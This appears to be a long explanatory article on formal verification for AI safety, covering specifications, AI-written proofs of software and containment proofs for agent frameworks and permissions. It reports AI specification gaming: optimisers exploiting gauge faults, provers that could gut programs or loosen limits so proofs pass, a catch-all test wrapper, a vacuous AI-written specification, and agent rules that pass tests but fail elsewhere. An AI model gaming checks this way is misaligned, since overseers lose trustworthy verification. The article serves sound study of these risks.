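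A limit of one in a billion would be much more interesting, but only if it held for the worst order an attacker could choose, since attackers don't order at random. Probabilities can account for a machine that occasionally inserts a wrong letter, but they don't help much when nobody knows what a new sequence does. Dickson suspects that even a 50% guarantee about harm would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%.

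### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even if someone proves that a design for a DNA machine obeys its list, a buyer still has to know that the machine on the bench follows that design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Dickson thinks this would take constant physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept for their own systems. Checking is even harder for someone using a chatbot over the internet, because they can't see the system they are using.

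Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. A chip inside the machine would use a secret key to sign a statement of which software is running. Omohundro adds sensors that would erase the key if anyone tampered with the chip.

This would help a distant customer check the software, but it would not establish that the rest of the machine is as described. In the tank example, a signed statement could show that the controller runs the verified rule, but not that its gauge is in the right tank. Everyone would also have to trust the chip's maker, so inspections would still be necessary, though perhaps of fewer parts.

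### Defining harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, "never harm anyone" isn't yet a specification, because someone has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, the last of whom also helped to write the 2024 framework. Roughly, under their definition an action harms a person if

- the person ends up worse off than some default level, and
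- the action, as opposed to an alternative, caused this outcome when a better one was possible.

The word "caused" needs its own definition, because asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway can give the wrong answer. Suppose one pump floods a cellar at noon, and a second pump would have flooded it five minutes later. The first pump caused the flood, even though the cellar would have flooded without it. Halpern's definition of causation deals with this by letting us hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that the second pump never flooded the cellar. If we keep that fact and remove the first pump, the cellar stays dry, so the first pump was the cause.

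The default level is harder to choose, because mathematics can't determine it. Suppose a DNA machine refuses to make a gene therapy, and a patient stays ill. If the default is the patient's present health, the refusal did no harm. If it is the health that patients can normally expect with treatment, the refusal may have harmed them. People could reasonably choose either default, and the verifier's answer would depend on their choice.

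Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. They also consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that *it* believes is harmful. This avoids defining harm for every situation, but it would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

Another option is to learn the specification from what people do, but the same behaviour can fit many specifications. If an operator always keeps the tank between 60 and 80 units, the limit might be 85, 90 or 95, and watching the operator for longer won't reveal which. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data.

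Narrow tasks don't need a general definition of harm. Ammann would specify which states a system must avoid and leave the rest of what people want to a separate specification. The tank's rule, for example, forbids levels above 95 without mentioning harm. An engineer chose that limit knowing that an overflow would be bad, and everyone can see it.

### When the gauge becomes the target

People who can't specify what they care about often specify something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. The substitute becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it, a problem known as *Goodhart's law* after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be very accurate to remain reliable when an AI that is good at planning optimises for it.

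Suppose we require that the *gauge* never reads above 95. The gauge is accurate for all but 1 in 10,000 ways of running the pump. In those few, sloshing water makes the reading too low. If an engineer picks a plan without regard to sloshing, the chance of a false reading is 0.01%, and the rule is good.

Suppose an AI compares 100,000 plans and chooses the one that stores the most water while obeying the rule. About ten of the plans will probably cause false readings. Only those plans can put more than 95 units in the tank without breaking the rule, so the AI will likely choose one of them. Preferring more water is enough to lead it to this choice, even if it knows nothing about sloshing and doesn't want to deceive anyone.

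The verifier can't catch this, because the gauge does stay at or below 95. Capping the specification's value doesn't help either, because the pressure comes from the task of storing water. To fix the rule, we would have to specify the true level and include the gauge's faults in the world model.

The same problem came up when Omohundro proposed writing the design rules for bridges in Lean, so that an AI could prove that its designs follow them. A critic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could find a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said that proofs would have to cover everything an adversary could do. That requires new rules based on a model of the adversary.

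Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and so face the same difficulty. They suggest having AI criticise proposed specifications and look for cases where two of them conflict. In the tank example, the AI might look for plans that satisfy either a rule about the gauge or a rule about the true level, but not both. It could find the sloshing only if the world model included it.

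### Will AI help in time?

Dickson accepts that AI is likely to get better at writing proofs, so he might not dispute Kleppmann's (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI will make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. But he doubts that AI will soon help much with models and specifications. Human experts have spent something like millions of hours on the relevant physics, biology and brain scanning. He argues that AI that only matched them might not make a decisive difference, even in very large numbers, and that waiting for superintelligence would defeat the purpose.

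This seems too pessimistic about expert labour, since a thousand times as many biologists would surely learn more about viruses. But they would still have to do experiments, and having more biologists wouldn't make cells grow faster.

Ammann expects AI to help sooner, much as it already helps programmers. An assistant could draft parts of a model, search the scientific literature and show people surprising consequences of what they have written. Ammann doesn't want to automate the work completely, because an AI might put mistakes in the model, by accident or on purpose. People would have to be able to check every part.

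An assistant might notice that the model of the tank assumes nothing else flows in, and ask whether rain could. This question is useful and easy to ask, but someone has to check whether the tank has a lid to answer it.

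## AI systems that write the proofs

AI can already do most of the work of writing a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic's AI model, Claude, worked largely on its own and wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. By comparison, the seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long and took experts around 20 person-years.

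Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The statement to be proved about a piece of software can run to thousands of lines, and a mistake in it can make a correct proof useless.

### Propose, check, repair

A language model writes a proof and a proof assistant checks it. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns an error message showing what still needs proving, and the model tries again.

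Take the earlier program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeats x := x + y, then y := x + y. Suppose we ask a model to prove that x never falls below 1. The exchange might go like this:

1. The model proposes the invariant x ≥ 1.
2. The proof assistant confirms that it is true at the start, but can't derive x + y ≥ 1 from x ≥ 1. It reports this as an open goal.
3. The open goal mentions y and the invariant doesn't, so the model adds y ≥ 1.
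4. The proof assistant confirms that each pass preserves the stronger invariant, and accepts the proof.

Finding loop invariants, which Dijkstra thought needed "invention", has kept programmers away from verification. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) explains that users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often have to supply these invariants and similar hints, and that most developers have never learned the logic this takes. Dafny's researchers therefore proposed a tool in which a language model writes the hints.

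*RAIN* (2026) argues that connecting an ordinary coding agent to Rocq isn't enough for larger projects, and presents an agent that imitates how human experts build proofs. Rocq still checks whether each proof is valid.

Kleppmann writes that with language models "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same applies to a model that is trying to deceive us. This protection depends on the checker and the statement of the theorem.

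*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a project that made this a working rule. AI agents wrote most of a proof about a processor design. They could change invariants freely, but they needed the researchers' approval to change the hardware design or the specification. To see why, suppose an agent is proving that our tank never exceeds 95 units. A bad invariant can at worst make the proof fail, but if the agent changes the limit to 950, the proof succeeds and the tank can overflow.

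Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a proof checker. Seven months later, two checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An attacker might also try to crash the checker, which matters when the checker runs inside an operating system's kernel, as it did for Necula and Lee's packet filters.

*Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for the modern successors of those filters, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers proved that the checker returns an error code for every proof certificate that doesn't meet its specification. They then generated about 64 million corrupted certificates and gave each one to Keel and to the unverified checker in another system, BCF. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The BCF checker failed in several ways, and some certificates could have halted a machine whose kernel stops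 on warnings.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs these tests on open-source libraries, whose developers have already written the code that passes in each input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, that turned these tests into theorems. The project covered 239 tests from 123 libraries.

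Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, it also inserts checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's mathematical description of RISC-V and of a Linux process. The result is a theorem stating that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally. Nobody writes any of it by hand.
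3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude has to prove that one.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzz testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The theorem covers all of them, along with every response that the model allows from the operating system and every arrangement of the program in memory.

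A proof that a test never crashes can also show that the code it tests behaves correctly. Suppose a test compresses its input, decompresses the result, and deliberately crashes if the output differs from the original. Proving that this test never crashes also proves that the library restores the data correctly.

Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs. Lim and colleagues say that some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Another bug made the libexpat library write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

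Letting the prover change the program creates a new risk. Claude could "fix" any library by making it exit immediately on every input, and the theorem would be true because the patched program would never crash. To discourage this, the project penalized patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

### What the fuzz-test proofs cost and what they assume

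The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and produced about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each. Since one line of C usually compiles to several instructions, Claude's proofs are probably much longer than seL4's for the same amount of source code.

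These proofs are typically thirty times as long as the unreadable one that De Millo and colleagues imagined. People only need to examine the trusted base, which Lim and colleagues divide into three parts:

- the fuzz test and the theorem generated from it
- the mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux
- the Rocq checker, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on

The model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. Many real programs run several threads at once and load libraries at startup. OpenNET lists both, along with faulty hardware, among the risks the model leaves out.

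Most computers also don't use RISC-V. Compiling the same library for an Intel laptop produces a different program, which the theorem doesn't cover. In October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof covering a whole program on x86, the processor type in most laptops and servers. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. On either processor type, verifying the machine code directly means nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

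Claude also failed to prove some of the theorems it attempted. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those programs, along with the proofs for programs that needed no patches, and has invited others to check them.

### The second read

The theorem is about a fuzz test, which uses its library in only one way. Lim and colleagues built an example to show how much such a theorem can leave out.

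Their library reads data from a stream in chunks. It stores the size of the stream in *cap* and its current position in *pos*. When a program asks for *len* bytes, the library does this:

```
if len > cap then len := cap
copy len bytes, starting at position pos
pos := pos + len
```

The first line should limit *len* to the number of bytes that remain, cap − pos, but it uses the size of the whole stream instead. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice.

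| | Position before | Bytes remaining | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 |

The second read copies 16 bytes that lie beyond the end of the stream. Those bytes could belong to anything, such as a password.

The fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At the first read pos is 0, so cap equals cap − pos and the mistake has no effect. Claude could therefore prove that the test never crashes on any input up to 64 MB, even though any program that reads twice can trigger the bug. In Hoare's terms, the test supplies an unwritten precondition, pos = 0, that ordinary users of the library don't satisfy.

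Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with what they call verification harnesses. A verification harness treats its input as a list of instructions for using the library, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close". Since the theorem covers every input, it then covers every sequence of calls. The harness has to exclude sequences that break the library's own rules, because a program that reads from a closed stream may crash through no fault of the library. One can write such rules in Pnueli's temporal logic, for example

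G(read → open),

which means that the stream must be open whenever a program reads from it.

These theorems are harder to prove. A proof for a fuzz test with one read needs no invariant about pos, but a proof for any number of reads needs one, such as pos ≤ cap. If we correct the first line of the library, each read preserves this invariant because it moves pos forward by at most cap − pos. Real libraries track far more than one position. Lim and colleagues have written harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as a challenge for AI provers.

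An AI agent works out each library's rules from its code and documentation, so the agent's mistakes can end up in the theorem. If the agent wrongly concluded that a program may read only once, the harness would exclude the second read and the bug would go undetected again. Lim and colleagues checked their harnesses by hand.

### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and wrote specifications specially for the software it wanted to verify. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. People worked with one AI agent to write the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

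The proofs cover several security properties of Signal's code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the first key exchange. They apply to the machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues call them the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

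The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people have to trust, and which they would have to read to know what the proofs guarantee. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

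| | seL4 (2009) | Fuzz tests (2026) | Signal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | The kernel does only what its specification allows | The test never crashes on inputs below 64 MB | An attacker can't break certain protections for messages |
| Where the specification came from | Experts wrote it | Software generated it from existing tests | People wrote it with an AI agent |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 180 million for all the programs | 6.5 million |
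| What it describes | C code | RISC-V machine code | AArch64 machine code |

The Signal proofs, too, are about a test program. It sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026), but doesn't use all of libsignal. Cryptographic proofs also normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, which verifying the code can't establish.

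### Correct proofs of useless statements

A theorem can be true without being evidence that the software works. The worst case is a *vacuous* specification, which every program satisfies. Suppose someone specifies the tank with a drain that removes at least 6 units a minute and, because of a typo, at most 5. No drain fits that description, so the verifier will accept any plan. A specification that requires only partial correctness has a similar weakness, because any program that loops forever satisfies it.

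AI agents make such mistakes when they write tests. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a library, guesses properties that its functions should have, and tests them on many generated inputs. One test passed at first because the agent had wrapped it in a block that caught every error. When the agent reviewed its work, it noticed this and removed the block. The test then failed and exposed a real bug.

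Perhaps more often, a specification is too weak. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) verifies a bitset, which can store a set of numbers from 0 to 127 as 128 bits. Inserting 5 changes the bit for 5 to 1. If the specification required only that the set contain a number after we insert it, a program that changes all 128 bits to 1 would pass. The specification must also require that inserting a number leaves every other number as it was. Crichton's does this by requiring the bitset to behave like an ordinary mathematical set.

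The zlib theorem from earlier has the same gap. A program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it, and so would one that used a format no other software could read. OpenNET reports that Claude ruled out the second possibility for a different version of zlib, the one in the Linux kernel, by proving that it follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the format.

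A specification can also describe the wrong thing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author fuzz-tested a verified implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that supports every running Lean program. The proof covered the zlib code and assumed that the runtime worked.

Sometimes a proof covers a description of the design rather than the program itself. Crichton gives the example of Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. One can describe Raft in the modelling language TLA+ and prove the description correct, but TLA+ can't check that a program written in Rust follows it.

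In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, announced that a Claude model had translated a software kit into Lean and TLA+ and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real. But they argue that such a run can't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification the AI wrote. Their argument is sound, although they work for a verification company that has an interest in its conclusion.

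### How often does AI misjudge what a program should do?

Maaz and colleagues measured something close to this. Their agent, running on a 2025 version of Claude, produced 984 bug reports about more than 100 Python packages, each reporting that a program had violated a property the agent had attributed to it. The researchers selected 50 reports and found that 56% described real bugs. The rest were false alarms, where the program was right and the agent's property or test was wrong. The researchers also had the model rank all its reports, and 86% of those with top scores described real bugs.

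One false alarm concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems. If someone had asked an AI to change the function until it could prove the property, the AI would have introduced a bug, and its proof would still have been valid.

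The 56% is a poor guide to today's models, which are much better, and the researchers picked the 50 reports by hand. It also counts only one kind of error, because when the agent chose a property that was too weak, the test passed and produced no report. Proofs can miss the same error. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, whereas one that is too strong makes the proof fail, which leads someone to investigate.

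### Testing the specification

One way to catch a weak specification is to check whether it accepts an obviously wrong program, such as the bitset with every bit set to 1. Running a model alongside the real system it describes can reveal errors in the model.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, did this with the program that runs most Python code. Python has no precise definition, so they had AI agents copy the program's functions into Lean line by line. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a copy, the agents compared it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that hadn't written the copy then reviewed it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

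The copies include the machine's quirks. For instance, in the function that counts the items in a range, numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, as they do in C. A proof about this copy therefore can't repeat the mistake in Bentley's proof of binary search, which treated the machine's integers as if they had no size limit.

Such comparisons are only tests. If a copy is wrong on one input in 10,000, a test on 30,000 random inputs will miss the error about 5% of the time. If the copy is wrong on one input in a million, the same test will miss the error about 97% of the time. The second agent's review helps, but two agents running on the same model may miss the same errors.

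Anthropic and Theorem compared a specification with real behaviour on a larger scale. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a written specification of the language. OpenNET reports that Anthropic and Theorem ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so programs behaved differently because of known edge cases. If the proof is right, the differences come from the specification or something else in the trusted base.

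People can also read the specification. In the processor project, the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions that the agents had written. Crichton wrote most of the bitset's specification by hand and left most of the proof to AI. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype that lets teams divide the work in a similar way. People discuss and approve a description of what the software should do, an agent writes the code, and a verification tool called Verus checks a proof that the two match. Where a proof isn't possible, the team uses tests instead.

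### The obstacles that remain

AI has removed much of the labour that made program proofs impractical, and people no longer have to find the invariants themselves. It also weakens another of De Millo and colleagues' objections, that an old proof would be useless once the program changed, because agents can write a new one, as Claude did after each patch. This matters for SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library. Microsoft is using Lean to verify the Rust code its engineers write, and they keep rewriting that code to run faster on particular hardware, so the proofs have to be updated too.

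The limits that Turing and Rice discovered still apply. For instance, when Claude couldn't prove that a fuzz test never crashes, the failure alone didn't show whether there was a bug.

People still have to decide what to prove and which model to prove it about. AI can help with this too, as it did with Signal's specifications and the copies of Python's functions. For software, Dickson's doubt that AI would soon help much with models already looks too pessimistic. But software is unusually easy to check against its model, because a computer can quickly run both on thousands of inputs. Nobody can speed up the tank's drain, so showing that its model is wrong in fewer than one minute in a million would still take nearly six years.

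## Proof checks on what AI agents do

An AI agent's environment is easiest to model when people have already written it down as rules. For example, an agent working on a company's computers can read files, run programs and send requests over the internet only as far as its permissions allow. We can find out whether the permissions ever allow a particular action by reasoning about the rules, without measuring anything.

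Engineers usually call such a set of rules a policy, but we'll call it a set of permission rules to avoid confusion with the policy an AI system uses to choose its actions.

### Checking an agent's permissions

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running AI agents, treats every agent as untrusted. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files and programs it can use, and a separate supervisor compares each outgoing request with the permission rules (NVIDIA, 2026). Another component, the policy prover, checks whether those rules stay within the maximum permissions the organization has set.

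Agents that run for hours may ask for more permissions along the way. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, warns that reviewing permissions stops working at the scale of agents, and builds on earlier proofs about access rules at Amazon's cloud business. zredlined (2026), in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, describes an April 2026 version of the prover that checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write to places it was only supposed to read.

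Here is how the second question works. Suppose an organization wants an agent to read code on GitHub but not change it, and the rules allow two things:

- Any program may send *read* requests to GitHub's API, the interface meant for other software.
- The program git may connect to GitHub, because the agent needs it to download code.

The second rule looks harmless, but git uses its own protocol, so the restriction to read requests doesn't apply to it. For any request, let A mean that it goes through the API, G that it comes from git, and W that it changes something. The rules allow a request if

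(A and not W) or G.

We want to know whether an allowed request can change something, so we ask whether any choice of true and false satisfies

((A and not W) or G) and W.

This is a satisfiability problem, like the earlier 3-SAT puzzle. W has to be true, which makes "A and not W" false, so G has to be true. Making G and W true and A false satisfies the formula, and the solver returns this choice as a counterexample, which describes an agent using git to upload changes.

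If we delete the second rule, the formula becomes "A and not W and W", which nothing can satisfy. This proves the rules then allow no request that changes the code.

The counterexample could be a false alarm. If the agent's GitHub key only permits reading, GitHub will refuse the upload. We could add a variable for what the key permits, and the solver would then find a violation only if the key permits writing.

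Real rules also include addresses, port numbers and file names. OpenShell's prover uses Z3, a solver that can handle numbers and text as well as true-or-false values. It can compare the rules with a ceiling by looking for a request that the rules allow and the ceiling forbids. For example, if the rules allow ports 400 to 500 and the ceiling allows only port 443, port 400 is a violation. A third-party guide, *policy prover*, lists ready-made queries of this kind, such as whether an agent can run a program that isn't on the approved list.

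The prover can only reason about the features in its model. OpenShell's developers have built an experimental version for approving new permissions automatically, and it returns "unsupported" when it encounters certain rules it can't yet model. This is safer than ignoring those rules, which could make a false statement look proved.

AI agents may also write the rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent could write rules that pass the existing tests but fail badly on other inputs. Google has therefore released a framework, also based on Z3, for proving properties of rules written in its Common Expression Language.

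By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether one would permit more than the other. Permission languages avoid this problem by being less powerful than programming languages. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives this as one reason for adopting Cedar, a language in which a computer can always determine whether one set of rules permits more than another.

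These proofs compare one text with another, so they don't show that the supervisor enforces the rules. They also don't show that permitted requests are harmless. For example, an agent allowed to post GitHub comments can put a password in one.

### Two permitted actions in a row

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a customer database and post to a public forum. Each action is reasonable by itself, but an agent that does both can publish the customers' addresses. If the rules apply to each request separately, they must either forbid one of the actions completely or allow the leak.

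Rules that remember past actions can do better. Suppose the supervisor keeps a label that starts as "public" and changes to "secret" when the agent reads the database. The supervisor allows posting only while the label is "public". The invariant is that if the label is "public", the agent has not read the database. This is true at the start, and only reading the database could make it false, but that also changes the label to "secret". So the agent can never post after reading the database.

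*Tether* (2026) presents a rule engine that ranks information by secrecy and updates a security state as the agent acts. The engine comes with machine-checked proofs. Raman says that Cedar gives OpenShell a way to add rules about the order of events, the kind of property Pnueli's temporal logic describes.

The label has to follow the data when an agent copies it. If the agent copies the database into a file and starts a second program that posts the file, the supervisor has to trace the file's contents back to the database. Tether therefore tracks which programs start which others, how data moves between files, and what goes out over the network. If the tracking misses a copy, that copy stays labeled "public" and the leak goes through, even though the proof about the rules is correct. Tether's developers use fuzz testing as well as proofs.

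### A theorem for any model output

Most agents act through a framework, a program that carries out the actions specified in the AI model's output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved safety properties of PocketFlow, a small framework. They believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework.

Their proof assumes nothing about the AI except that any action it returns belongs to one of the types the framework accepts. PocketFlow has four such types.

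The theorem describes each step by four things: the framework's state s, the AI's action a, the event e that the framework causes outside itself, and the new state s′. If the framework refuses an action, e is an event with no effect. The safety specification Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is acceptable. There are two assumptions:

1. In a simplified version of the framework, every step is acceptable, whatever actions the AI chooses.
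2. The detailed version refines the simplified one, as in the seL4 proof. Matching steps respond to the same action, and if the simplified step is acceptable, so is the detailed one.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, every step of the detailed version is acceptable for every possible AI. The proof matches any run of the detailed version, step by step, with a run of the simplified version that uses the same actions. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so each step of the simplified run is acceptable, and therefore each matching step of the detailed run is too.

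For PocketFlow, the specification allows an agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, use only approved tools, and take at most a set number of steps. For the file rule, the framework records every file it reads, and the invariant is that every recorded file is in the workspace. The invariant is true at first because the record is empty. When the AI requests a file, the framework checks the location, then reads and records the file if it is in the workspace and does nothing otherwise. The invariant stays true in both cases, so the proof holds whichever file the AI requests.

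Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) per run. The Dafny verifier then checked each path through an agent's program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

### What can get around the framework

The theorem protects the outside world only if every effect the agent can have goes through the framework. Moon and Varshney call this *effect exclusivity*, and their proof assumes it. A verified framework would not have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if the agents could still reach the package registry some other way. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, in case something bypasses the framework.

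Even a simple rule about files needs an accurate model of the computer. Suppose a framework decides whether a file is in the folder /work by checking that its location begins with "/work/". The location "/work/../secrets" passes the check, but ".." means "go up one folder", so it leads out of /work. If the model treats locations as plain text, someone could prove that this framework is safe even though it allows access to files outside the folder.

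The guarantee's value also depends on which actions the framework lets the AI request. If one permitted action is to run any command the AI chooses, the theorem shows only that the framework runs commands. Moon and Varshney say safety then depends on how narrow an interface the framework's designers choose.

Moon and Varshney also found a specification that checked nothing. The second example agent looked up documents before answering, but the template for its specification had no field for document lookups. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the list that the rule applied to empty, so the rule was true whatever the agent did. The specification still passed all their tests for worthless specifications, which removed most of the invariant or planted a plausible mistake and required the proof to fail. When they hid the code from the AI, it used the nearest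 available field instead, and the rule restricted the agent.

Some harms can't be specified in this framework. A specification can mention the type of an action, its details, the resulting event and the state, but not the meaning of what the AI writes. It can require that a message go to an approved address and contain at most 500 characters, but not that it be true. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that this excludes deception and manipulation, which they leave to other methods. Proofs can miss harm from other kinds of action for a similar reason. We can prove that every payment is below £1,000 and goes to an approved supplier, but not that the company owes the money, because that depends on facts outside the framework.

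Moon and Varshney rate their guarantee as "universal" and the guarantees of sandboxes as only "empirical". The second rating is fair for most sandboxes, but not for a verified kernel like seL4, whose proof also holds no matter what the programs running on it do.

### Commands to a robot

NVIDIA says that OpenShell can also control access to systems that operate physical devices. Permission rules can determine whether an agent may command a robot, but whether the robot's next step will hit a wall depends on physics. In August 2026, OpenShell's researchers published a note on whether formal methods can govern AI-generated robot actions.

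*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies a shield to a four-legged robot controlled by a language model. The model turns ordinary-language commands into actions, with no guarantee that these respect the robot's physical limits or its mission. The shield works like the one for the hot-water tank, and its specification can include arithmetic on the fixed-length numbers that computers use.

To see what the world model must contain, suppose a robot's sensor shows a wall 2 metres ahead, and the reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. Each step moves the robot between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The wall is at least 1.9 metres away, so n steps are safe if

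0.6 × n < 1.9.

The shield allows three steps because they take the robot at most 1.8 metres. It blocks a fourth, even though four average steps would cover 2 metres and might leave the robot just short of the wall.

On a wet floor, the robot might slide 0.8 metres per step, so three steps could take it 2.4 metres, and the shield would have allowed a collision. Reading the sensor before every step helps because the shield would detect that the robot had gone too far, but the robot could still slide into the wall on the last step.

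For GitHub, the organization could remove a possible violation by deleting a rule. But editing the model doesn't change how far a robot slides, so an engineer has to measure that distance on every kind of floor the robot will walk on, and keep the robot off any floor type that hasn't been measured.

### When the agent learns the model

An engineer can't measure everything in a busy warehouse, so a robot that works there could learn a world model from its own experience. The learned model's error is called the *abstraction error*, which can be defined as the biggest difference between the model's probabilities and the real ones.

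*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes agents that keep measuring this error while they work. It is a research agenda by Florent Delgrange and reports no experiments. Delgrange says current estimates of the error are cautious and often assume that the data will keep coming from the same sources or that the agent has already explored everywhere.

These assumptions are a problem because learning changes where the agent goes. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trains mainly in one corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it.

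Suppose the robot has made 10,000 trips, 10 of them through the shortcut. The model is exactly right about the corridor. It gives the shortcut no risk of a collision, when the real risk is 10% a trip. Averaged over all the trips, the error is

(10 ÷ 10,000) × 0.1 = 0.0001.

This low error looks excellent, but it rises a thousandfold, to 0.1, if the robot switches to the shortcut for every trip. The data might not have shown any collisions there, because the chance of 10 trips through the shortcut without a collision is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

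One remedy is *safe policy improvement*. The system keeps every world model that is still plausible given the data, and changes its behaviour only if the change improves results under all of them. After 10 trips through the shortcut without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that the risk of a collision per trip is below about 26%. If the corridor is known to be safer than that, the system rejects the shortcut. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 trips without a collision, with the traffic staying the same throughout. Delgrange says that methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't yet scale to general environments.

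Delgrange also suggests having a language model write a new world model, as a program, when something changes, for example when a corridor is blocked. A model checker would then check the program for contradictions and violations of the specification. The checker could reject a program that contradicts itself, but it might pass one that puts the blockage in the wrong corridor, a mistake that would show up only when the robot went there.

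### A gate for critical infrastructure

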